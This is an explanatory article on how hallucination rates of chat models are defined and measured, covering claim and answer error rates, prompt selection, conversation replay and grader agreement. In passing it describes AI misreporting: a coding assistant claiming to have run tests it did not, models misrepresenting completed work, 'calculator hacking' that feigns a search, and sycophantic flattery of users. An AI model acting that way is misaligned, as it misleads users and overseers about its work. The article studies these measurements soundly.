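# Measuring hallucination in chat models: the share of answers with any factual error and the share with a serious one

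## What counts as a hallucination, and what the rate is a share of

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces in the same fluent, assured prose as its true ones. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous quantities of text, which has no labels to show which sentences are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong. Developers now publish figures for how often their models hallucinate, often in a system card, the document released with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

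In these tests, a prompt is what the user sends to the model, together with any earlier conversation, and an answer is the text that comes back. A claim is one checkable statement of fact in the answer, so "the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, stands in Paris" contains two. A grader, which may be a person or another language model, decides whether each claim is true and, in some tests, how serious an error is. Dividing an answer into claims takes judgment. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. A grader that does so can mark a careful answer wrong for a claim it doesn't contain.

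### Factual errors and their neighbors

A factual error is a false claim about the world. For example, a model makes a factual error if it answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, because Jon Fosse won it. The claim is an error regardless of how the prompt was worded or what the model's training text contained.

In much of the research literature, the test is instead whether an answer is faithful to a document that the user has supplied. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the text in the prompt.

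An answer can also be wrong without counting as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023. A user asks about the latest Summer Olympics and the model names Tokyo, which was correct until Paris hosted the Games in 2024. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. They separate the two because a model with outdated knowledge needs newer information, while a model that invents things needs to hold back when it is unsure. The user still gets a wrong answer, though, and a grader who compares claims with the world will score it as one.

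An unsupported claim, which the grader can neither confirm nor refute, is a milder fault than a contradicted one. For some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader could mark each claim true, false or unsure. Anyone calculating an error rate from these marks has to decide whether "unsure" counts as an error. In an abstention, the model says it does not know instead of giving a specific answer. This contains no factual error about the matter in question, so a model that abstains more often can have a lower error rate without knowing any more.

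False reports of the model's own actions are harder to classify. A coding assistant that says it has run the tests when it has not has made a false claim about the world, but OpenAI classifies such reports as deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one test for false reports of completed work and another for answers that fail to mention that the search tool was unavailable, both outside its section on hallucinations. But the GPT-5 card's section on deception uses the verb "hallucinate" for earlier models that made up information when a browsing tool was unreliable.

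### A word without an agreed meaning

The term "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means vivid perception without any external stimulus (*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, 2026). *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) traces its technical use to 2000, when two computer-vision researchers applied it to software that sharpens an image by generating new pixels. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy used it to describe an early neural language model that made up web addresses. Machine translation researchers used it for output unrelated to the source sentence, and summarization researchers used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Using it to mean simply a factual mistake became more common with the launch of ChatGPT.

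The older senses of "hallucination" are still in use. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 papers on hallucination and found that only 44 defined the word. They counted 31 distinct frameworks for it across the literature.

A second audit, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026), sorted papers by how they define hallucination. It covered the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 32 (35%) use the word for confident error, and 36 (40%) use it for any factual error, however hesitantly the model states it. Another 19 (21%) use it for output unfaithful to a supplied document, and the remaining four (4%) use it for output that is inconsistent with itself.

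Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers and collected the replies before revealing their own hypotheses. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

The percentages depend on how Kim and colleagues read each paper, and another reader could classify some papers differently. For example, they put *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues argue in it that factual error and hallucination are separate things. The 35% is probably only precise enough to be read as "about a third". The broader finding, that no definition is used by a majority of papers, would still hold if a good many papers were reclassified.

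Kim and colleagues propose defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the answer does not openly express doubt. "It was 1987" is a hallucination if the year is wrong, while "I'm not sure, maybe 1987" is expressed uncertainty. They would report expressed uncertainty separately because they consider a confident error more dangerous, since it gives the reader no cue to check. They then split hallucinations by asking the same question again with different wording, instructions and settings for how the model picks its words. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it.

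Their experiment shows how much the rate depends on such choices. They put short factual questions to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and labeled the questions that the models got wrong. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 98% of those questions counted as hallucinations. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 68%, with no change to the models. Part of the fall comes from a generous labeling rule. A question no longer counts as a hallucination if the model never answers it correctly and expresses doubt under at least one variant of the wording, even if its answer to the original wording was confident and wrong.

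OpenAI also describes hallucinations as confident false statements, but the rate in its GPT-5 system card is the share of factual claims that contain errors, regardless of how confidently the model states them. "Factual error" is a more exact term for what such rates measure.

### Numerator, denominator, prompts

Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". That depends on the definition of hallucination, and also on the rate's numerator (the faults counted), its denominator (the total they come from) and the prompts that produced the answers.

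Developers and testers use "hallucination rate" to mean different fractions. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI uses it for the share of claims that are wrong, and in the GPT-6 Astra card, for the share of answers that contain any error. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 is wrong on 10% of the questions, but its Artificial Analysis rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

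For the longer answers that chat models give, the main measures are these:

- The claim error rate is the number of wrong claims divided by all claims checked, across all answers.
- The any-error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one factual error, however small.
- The serious-error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error that the grader judges serious. The GPT-5 card uses the word "major".

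An invented example illustrates the arithmetic. A user asks about paracetamol, and the model replies: "Paracetamol lowers fever and eases mild pain. Americans call it acetaminophen, and the brand Tylenol went on sale in 1956. Healthy adults can take up to 8 grams a day. An overdose can destroy the liver. Many cold remedies also contain it, and it does little against inflammation."

The answer makes eight claims, and two of them are wrong. It gives the wrong year for Tylenol's launch, which was 1955, but that error is harmless. It also gives a daily dose that is double the usual adult limit of 4 grams, which could kill someone. The claim error rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%. The answer counts once toward the share of answers with any error, even though it contains two, and once toward the share with a serious error, because of the dose.

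A second example answer, about the Eiffel Tower, makes four claims and contains one trivial error, giving the height as 331 meters instead of 330.

| Measure | First answer alone | Both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim error rate | 2 of 8 claims (25%) | 3 of 12 claims (25%) |
| Any-error rate | 1 of 1 answer (100%) | 2 of 2 answers (100%) |
| Serious-error rate | 1 of 1 answer (100%) | 1 of 2 answers (50%) |

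If the developer then releases a new version that corrects the date and the height but still gets the dose wrong, the claim error rate drops from 3 in 12 (25%) to 1 in 12 (about 8%). That is an absolute reduction of about 17 percentage points and a relative reduction, meaning the fall as a percentage of the old rate, of 67%. The serious-error rate stays at 50% because the user with a fever still gets the wrong dose.

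Gaps between claim-level and answer-level rates appear in real data. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested systems that look up passages of law and then write an answer from them. One system, which paired GPT-5 with a keyword search, answered 149 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation, with an average of about 18 claims per answer. The claim-level rate was 1.5%, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

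The 1.5% is an average of the rates for the individual answers. The rate changes with the denominator, and dividing the system's 51 faulty claims by all of its claims gives about 1.9%.

Das and colleagues also give stricter figures of 0.9% of claims and 10.7% of answers, which count only contradicted claims. These figures need some caution. On the study's other set of questions, about a civil code in French, the same system has a strict answer-level rate of 16.6% and a looser one of 8.3%. The strict rate cannot be the higher of the two if the strict count is a subset of the looser one.

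Answers that contain no claims can lower a model's hallucination rate, depending on what the rate is a share of. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models that write code refer to software packages that do not exist. It counts any reply without usable code as a refusal. Refusals mention no packages, so they lower the share of outputs that contain an invented package but do not affect the share of package mentions that are invented. Refusals ranged from 1.3% of outputs for one model to 31.5% for another, enough to distort a comparison of the two models by share of outputs.

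A hallucination rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Developers take production prompts from what users send to a deployed model, or choose them to resemble it. User-flagged prompts are a harder test because they come from real conversations in which a user reported that an earlier model's answer was factually wrong. OpenAI used user-flagged prompts for the GPT-6 Astra card, where it cautions that it expects much higher error rates on them than in production.

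To interpret a hallucination rate in a system card, a reader therefore needs to know which prompts the developer used, who judged the answers, and how often that judge is wrong. The reader also needs to know whether the developer counted wrong claims, answers with any error, or answers with a serious error.

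## Which real prompts are tested, and what each choice measures

People ask chat assistants to fix a sentence, tell a joke or write code, as well as to explain a diagnosis or a tax rule. A developer measuring factual errors has to choose which of these requests to test, and the error rate depends heavily on that choice.

OpenAI has used four kinds of prompt set. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, it tested its models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations in general. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for two models OpenAI added to ChatGPT that month, has three narrower sets: prompts from fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

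### Representative and fact-heavy prompts

A representative set contains each kind of request in the same proportion as real use, so the error rate estimates how often users encounter an error. OpenAI does not explain in the GPT-5 card how it achieved this. It could have taken a random sample of what users sent, or picked prompts that resemble one. The title of the results chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, suggests a sample, but the phrase in the text, "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations", is less specific.

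Some everyday prompts call for no facts, and including them lowers the any-error rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers contain no checkable claims and 60 of the other 600 contain an error. The any-error rate is 6% if the developer counts all the answers, but 10% if it drops the prompts that led to no claims. The claim error rate is the same either way. OpenAI does not say whether it dropped such prompts from the GPT-5 set. The four models in its chart averaged between 5.9 and 7.7 correct claims per answer, which is consistent with a set weighted toward factual questions, though long answers to a mixed set could produce the same averages.

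By May 2026, OpenAI's primary set consisted of prompts representative of "factuality-heavy" ChatGPT conversations, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The August card has the same description. OpenAI does not define "factuality-heavy" or give the share of ChatGPT use that it covers, so outsiders cannot convert a rate on this set into a rate for all use. Suppose that 30% of prompts are factuality-heavy, and that a model makes an error in 10% of its answers to those and 1% of its answers to the rest. Its any-error rate across all use would be 3.7%, compared with 10% on the factuality-heavy set.

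OpenAI says in the August card that it selected all three sets to show where the model is "most likely to hallucinate", and that the rates "do not reflect production prevalence". The May card has the same disclaimer. The GPT-5 card's section on hallucinations has no such disclaimer, which makes sense if the prompts in that test were representative.

OpenAI uses hard prompts because they give a more sensitive signal of progress. If a model errs on 1% of 500 prompts, a fall from five errors to two or three could easily be luck. If it errs on 30% of 500 harder prompts, halving its errors from 150 to 75 is very unlikely to be chance. This helps a developer compare two versions of a model, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know how often ChatGPT is wrong.

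### Medical, legal and financial prompts

The high-stakes set in the August card consists of "difficult medical, legal, and financial prompts". OpenAI links its other two sets to ChatGPT conversations but does not say where the high-stakes prompts came from. They may be real questions, or experts may have written them.

It also does not say what made a prompt difficult. A question could qualify because a doctor would find it hard or because earlier models got it wrong. Choosing questions the second way can distort a comparison between models. Either way, the error rate for routine questions, such as one about a cold remedy, is probably lower than the rate on this set.

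The stakes here depend on the topic, not on how serious an error is. In the August card, OpenAI reports the claim error rate and the any-error rate for all three sets. Under both measures, giving the wrong launch year for a painkiller counts as much as stating a lethal dose.

### Conversations that users flagged

User-flagged prompts are useful because they come from real failures that bothered someone, but they leave out errors that users did not notice or report. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject is less likely to spot a wrong date, so the reports probably lean toward errors that are easy to see, such as a dead link or a false statement about the user's own town. Some users will also have reported correct answers as wrong, and OpenAI does not describe how, or whether, it confirmed the reports.

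OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) measure both whether the new model's answer to these prompts contains any factual error and whether it repeats the particular error that the user reported.

For example, suppose a user asks an old model about the Sydney Opera House, and the model replies that the building opened in 1975. The user flags the year, which should be 1973. The developer then gives the same question to a new model:

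- If the new model also says 1975, the answer counts as an error on both measures.
- If it says 1973 but calls the architect, Jørn Utzon, Swedish instead of Danish, the answer contains an error but does not repeat the reported one.
- If it leaves out the opening year and gets everything else right, the answer passes on both measures.

The repeat rate can therefore fall sharply while users get almost as many wrong answers as before. In the July card, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations, but repeated the reported errors "significantly less often". The any-error rate is the better guide to whether the answers have improved, while the repeat rate is useful for checking whether a known error has been fixed.

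The Astra card does not give the number of items in this test, according to Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. They say the card has "barely any details about the evaluation". The number of items determines how much the measured rate can vary by chance. If the true rate is 10%, a test with 200 prompts could easily produce anything from 6% to 14%, while a test with 2,000 would usually produce a rate between about 9% and 11%.

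### From a logged conversation to a test prompt

OpenAI does not explain in its sections on hallucination how it turns a conversation into a test prompt, but its researchers have described the process in detail for a related purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would produce disallowed content or deceive users. They did not measure ordinary factual errors, but anyone testing factual accuracy on real conversations has to solve the same practical problems.

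The team began by drawing user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model, so a chat with 40 user messages was 40 times as likely to contribute a prompt as a chat with one. For the forecasts in the July card, OpenAI instead sampled whole conversations at random and replaced only the final answer, so even a long chat counted once, at its last turn. The two methods could give different error rates if models make more mistakes late in a conversation.

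The sample excluded much of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies build on the models. They also left out every conversation with an attached file, so a factual test with the same exclusions would not measure how well a model answers questions about an uploaded contract.

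An automatic process then removed account identifiers and identifiable information. This protects users, but a grader may have no way to check an answer if, for example, the process deleted a local politician's name from the question.

For each sampled message, the researchers gave the new model the conversation up to and including that message and had it write the next answer. The grader judged only this new answer.

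In a replayed conversation, the earlier turns stay as the old model wrote them. Suppose the old model wrote that a museum opens on Mondays, and the user then asked for a Monday itinerary. The new model has to correct the mistake or repeat it. In real use, it would have written the earlier answer itself and might have got the opening days right. A replay can also hide errors, because it leaves out mistakes the new model might have made in earlier turns and carried into later ones.

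A developer testing a new model on user-flagged conversations has to cut each conversation before the faulty answer. If the user's complaint stays in, the new model can read what was wrong and correct it. The July and September cards do not describe where OpenAI cuts the conversations.

Williams and colleagues measured how much replaying conversations distorts the results. They ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations with users and compared the rates with those in real use. The model and the earlier turns were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the test environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. To isolate the effect of the earlier turns, they then compared these replays with GPT-5.4's behavior on GPT-5.2's conversations.

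The test environment caused most of the largest forecast errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is fairly reassuring about replaying another model's turns, at least for the behaviors studied. The result on environments is more worrying for factual tests that allow web search. If a user asked a question in March and a model answers it in September, the model may find pages that did not exist in March or miss pages that have since disappeared.

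### How choosing past failures tilts a comparison

A set of past failures can make a new model look better than the old one when it is not. Suppose each model errs half the time on the 10% of prompts it finds hard and 5% of the time on the rest, for an overall error rate of 9.5%. Suppose also that a prompt that is hard for the old model is no more likely than any other to be hard for the new one.

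The old model answers 10,000 prompts. It fails on 500 of its 1,000 hard prompts and on 450 of the other 9,000, and the developer collects these 950 failures as a test set. If the old model answers them again, it will get many right, because chat models choose their words partly at random and some of the failures were bad luck. This time it errs on 250 of the 500 hard prompts and about 23 of the other 450, or 29% of the set.

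For the new model, these 950 prompts are an ordinary mix of hard and easy, and it makes errors on about 90 of them (9.5%). It appears to have cut errors by two thirds, but a user who switched to it would see as many errors as before.

The apparent reduction is even larger if the developer compares the new model's answers with the ones users originally received from the old model. Those original answers were all wrong, so the old model's rate is 100%. Even the old model would appear to improve on that rate if it answered the same prompts again.

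| Baseline for the old model | Model under test | Rates compared | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged answers | The old model, run again | 100% and 29% | 71% |
| Logged answers | New model with unrelated hard prompts | 100% and 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Fresh run | New model with the same hard prompts | 29% and 29% | None |
| Fresh run | New model with unrelated hard prompts | 29% and 9.5% | 67% |

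The true reduction is zero in every row. A fresh run of the old model removes the effect of bad luck, but not the effect of choosing prompts that the old model finds hard. Successive models from one company probably share many weak spots, so a real comparison with a fresh run would fall between the last two rows.

OpenAI does not say in either the August card or the Astra card whether the old model's hallucination figures come from logged answers or a fresh run. In the August card, OpenAI notes that comparison values come from the latest versions of older models, and in the Astra card, it says that they "may reflect later versions". Both notes suggest fresh runs, since a logged answer comes from whatever version the user had at the time. But the notes apply to the cards as a whole and do not mention the flagged conversations.

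The July card is clearer about a different test, which forecasts changes in disallowed content. OpenAI replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 traffic with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two replays. This meant OpenAI ran the old model again, on prompts that nobody had selected for failure. The same design would work for factual errors.

How strongly the problem affects OpenAI's flagged set also depends on which models' errors users reported. The cards refer to "prior models" without naming them. If most of the reports concern models older than the ones being compared, the older model in the comparison is at less of a disadvantage, though it may still share some of its predecessors' weaknesses. The problem affects the repeat rate more than the any-error rate, because a new model can avoid repeating an old model's mistake by making a different one.

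Some evidence suggests that prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them are a poor guide to real use. Williams and colleagues compared replays of ordinary traffic with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replays of ordinary traffic predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance.

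The comparison covers few categories (four for GPT-5.4), and the results might differ for factual errors. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replaying ordinary traffic did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

### Offline tests and live traffic

All of these tests are offline, meaning the developer fixes a set of prompts in advance and has each model answer them. A developer can instead measure the answers that real users receive. One way to do this before a full release is an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one over the same period.

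An offline test gives both models identical prompts, so differences between users cannot explain the result. Live measurement captures how people respond to the new model, including the follow-up questions they ask because of its answers. But simply comparing live traffic before and after a release can mislead, because people may start asking harder questions when a better model arrives.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, both on a fixed set of messages and in early A/B tests. On the fixed set, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a relative reduction of 64%. In the A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two methods gave similar relative reductions, even though a score and a prevalence are different quantities.

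Simulated conversations and online experiments do not always give the same result. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses on that subject. The company says it will investigate the difference.

For factual errors, the GPT-5 and August 2026 cards have only offline results. The July card comes closest to an estimate for ordinary use, because OpenAI replayed approximately representative ChatGPT traffic and tracked a category called "fabricated facts". OpenAI calls the overall rate "very low" and says the model judging this category is known to be less precise. But it treats fabricated facts as a form of misalignment, alongside behaviors such as misrepresenting completed work, so the figure is not a count of ordinary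 mistakes.

### Public collections of real conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample its private traffic, but they can use conversations that people agreed to make public. Two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each contain about a million of these.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) used LMSYS-Chat-1M to build AuthenHallu, a benchmark for software that detects hallucinations. They kept English conversations with exactly two exchanges and removed any that were toxic, duplicated or incomplete, had redacted elements such as names, or had very short or very long questions. They grouped the remaining 48,000 or so by topic and discarded groups made up mostly of requests for stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively. From the 25,600 conversations left, they took 400 in proportion to the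 size of each group.

The benchmark uses the conversations closest to the center of each group, which are the most typical ones. Unusual questions are therefore probably rarer in the benchmark than in the original logs. It also keeps the groups of greetings and jokes, several of which had no hallucinations.

Three annotators with computing degrees independently labeled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. They agreed moderately on whether an answer contained a hallucination, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A single annotator labeled the other 200.

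Of the 800 question-and-answer pairs, 251 (31.4%) contained hallucinations. In 157 pairs, or 19.6% of the total, the answer conflicted with fact. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request and nine with the conversation itself. In one example of a conflict with the request, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes the drug instead, which it can do without saying anything false. The 19.6% figure is therefore a closer match to an any-error rate than the 31.4%, though it may be slightly low because each faulty pair received only one label.

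The more serious limitation is that AuthenHallu keeps the original answers, which 25 models wrote between April and August 2023. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, accounts for 45.75% of the conversations, and GPT-4 for 1.25% (five of 400). The benchmark shows that real users of those models often met factual errors, but it provides almost no evidence of how often users of a 2026 model do, unless someone reruns the prompts on that model and labels the new answers.

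Other benchmarks also take prompts from public logs. WildHallucinations (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) draws on WildChat and tests the accuracy of long answers to queries about real-world entities. Ren and colleagues also list HaluEval-Wild and WildBench among the benchmarks built on such logs. These sets are not necessarily representative, even though they use real users' questions. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe benchmarks made from WildChat, including WildHallucinations, as small sets of difficult prompts aimed at particular behaviors.

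Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, instead took a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last answer in each, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behavior with OpenAI's estimates from real traffic. The public data separated rare problems from common ones fairly well, and 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million problem, but far too coarse to show whether a new model makes half as many errors as the previous one.

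WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. About two thirds of those in the sample have only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for behaviors that the researchers associate with agentic use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, than for other behaviors. The agentic group includes fabricated facts, the category closest to factual error.

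## How errors are found, and how often the grader is wrong

A chat answer can contain dozens of claims. To find the errors, the tester splits the answer into separate claims, drops any that are irrelevant to the prompt, looks up the rest, and marks each one true, false or unsure. Language models now do most of this work because human checkers are slow and expensive. A mistake at any step changes the reported rate, even if the tested model stays the same.

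### From biographies to web searches

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three chat systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences each conveying one piece of information. A second group checked every fact against English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system, and each biography cost about $4 to check. The FActScore is the share of an answer's facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the answers in which the model did not abstain.

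Min and colleagues checked individual facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. To cut the cost of human checking, they also built automatic checkers, most of which retrieve passages from Wikipedia and ask a language model whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best checker came within two percentage points of the human score.

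Wikipedia covers famous people well, but chat users ask about many other things. LongFact, a 2024 benchmark, has questions about both specific objects and broad concepts. Its checker, SAFE, breaks an answer into facts, runs a series of Google searches for each one, and judges the fact from the short snippets in the results. Bang and colleagues report that SAFE originally ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time.

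Later tools changed individual steps. VeriScore checks only claims that can be verified, and FIRE either gives a verdict or searches again after each search. VeriFact (2025) adds missing context to claims that are unclear outside the answer. For example, "He won it again two years later" can't be checked without knowing the person, the prize and the year. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used VeriFact's instructions to split 170 Japanese answers into about 1,900 claims, which three professional annotators checked.

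### OpenAI's two-step procedure

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes two kinds of factual test. The first uses production prompts, and a language model with web access extracts claims from the answers and identifies major and minor errors. The second uses public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, and the card gives the full grading instructions for it. The card does not say whether the production grader follows the same instructions.

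In the first step of the public test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reads the prompt and the answer and lists the factual claims. Each claim must be a self-contained sentence, with names in place of pronouns. A claim is relevant if its subject appears in the prompt or is related to something that does. o3 leaves out anything imaginary, such as events in a short story, and lists a repeated claim only once. In OpenAI's worked example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims.

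In the second step, OpenAI groups the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to another instance of o3, together with the original prompt and the full answer. This instance can browse the web, making up to three searches per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure and records its reasoning and the passages it relied on.

Under the instructions, the checker should also ignore errors introduced in the first step. Suppose an answer says that most bats eat insects or fruit, but the claim is listed as "bats eat insects or fruit". Vampire bats make the listed claim false, but the original answer is still correct.

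If the tested model had no web access, the checker also ignores its statements about what the web contains. For example, the checker does not mark a model wrong for writing "no reliable information is available online about this person", even if a search finds plenty.

Checking ten claims together saves money but may reduce accuracy. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built on GPT-4.1 for claims from long research reports. It was right on 83.4% of claims checked one at a time, 77.9% in groups of five and 76.3% in groups of ten, while the cost per claim fell from $1.16 to $0.21. OpenAI's loss of accuracy from batching could be smaller, because these claims were harder than most in everyday chat and OpenAI uses a different checker, o3 with a browser.

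Giving the checker the whole answer is also risky, because a fluent answer can make each claim in it look plausible. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and full answer to the evidence, the share of claims that one small open model marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little, so this is probably a minor problem for a strong grader.

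### Choices that change the count

The tester first chooses how finely to split an answer into claims. If the Obama answer gave 2018 instead of 2017 as the end of his presidency, one of its six claims would be wrong, and the claim error rate would be 17%. If the tester treated each sentence as a claim, one of two would be wrong, and the rate would be 50%. The any-error rate would be the same either way. Splitting can also change the verdicts. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), earlier studies found that breaking claims down does not consistently make checking more accurate.

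Human annotators need rules for borderline cases. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, counts an answer as hallucinated if a supporting quotation is wrong, even when the main point is right. It counts two independent errors separately and accepts a date in the Islamic calendar if it matches the Gregorian one. Under these rules, 1,789 answers contained 2,419 errors.

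A more consequential choice is what to do with "unsure". The annotators in Niwa and colleagues' study found 929 claims that the evidence supported and 250 that it contradicted. They could not settle another 559, even though they had about nine web pages to consult for a typical claim. The same verdicts give three different error rates:

| Treatment of the 559 unsettled claims | Calculation | Claim error rate |
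|---|---|---|
| Count them as not wrong | 250 of 1,738 | 14% |
| Leave them out | 250 of 1,179 | 21% |
| Count them as errors | 809 of 1,738 | 47% |

FActScore is the strictest, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits can count against the model. OpenAI does not say in the GPT-5 card how it counts "unsure" grades in its error rates. This choice could affect how models compare as well as each model's error rate, because a model that gives more obscure details will probably leave the grader unsure more often.

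"False" and "unsure" are hard to tell apart. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human experts reviewed a language model's verdicts on encyclopedia claims and agreed least with its "refuted" verdicts. These disagreements were usually about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it.

The tester also has to decide on what date a claim must be true. Suppose a user asks in May who runs a company, and the chief executive leaves in July. An answer naming her was correct in May, but a grader searching in August may mark it false. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they tied every verdict to a date. Three of the six fact-checking models scored significantly differently when told that date. OpenAI's published instructions give no date, so the grader probably judges by what is on the web on the day of the check.

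They also don't tell the grader which websites to trust. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and companies. They excluded blogs and two fact-checking sites that might reveal the verdict. Without such a list, a grader can find the same wrong page as the tested model and mark the model's error as true.

The choice of source seems to affect the count of errors more than the count of correct claims. *FactAlign* (2024) used a version of SAFE that searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts.

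### What 75% agreement shows

OpenAI tested its production grader by having people independently judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". The card does not report how many claims people checked, how OpenAI chose them, or how often each side was right when they disagreed.

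Without those details, 75% is hard to interpret. If 90% of claims are true, a grader that marks every claim true will be right 90% of the time. It would look better than OpenAI's grader but catch no errors.

The figure also limits how low the error rates in the sample could have been. If the people and the grader could only mark a claim true or false, then one of them marked it false whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 25% of claims, so the shares they marked false must add up to at least 25%. For example, if the people marked 10% of the claims false, the grader must have marked at least 15% false. Either at least one of them found quite a high error rate, or OpenAI chose a sample with many doubtful claims, or some of the disagreements involved "unsure".

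Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa. With 75% raw agreement, kappa is 0.50 if both judges mark half the claims as false, but only about 0.22 if both mark a fifth of them as false. OpenAI reports neither kappa nor the numbers needed to calculate it.

Other studies suggest that 75% is not unusually low, because people often disagree with each other. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant field agreed on 72% of claims, with a kappa of 0.30. VeriScore agreed with the annotators on 69%, with a kappa of 0.27. The 69% may overstate VeriScore's accuracy, because the annotators relied mainly on the search results it had found.

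Language models and people agree more on some tasks. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several language models with human annotators and found 80% to 90% agreement with one annotator. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, so changing the grader alone could change a reported error rate. In *CAAFC* (2026), people and language models reached a kappa of 0.946 on whether claims were true. But the people didn't have to find the evidence themselves, and the comparison used only claims on which the language models were unanimous, which probably removed many hard cases.

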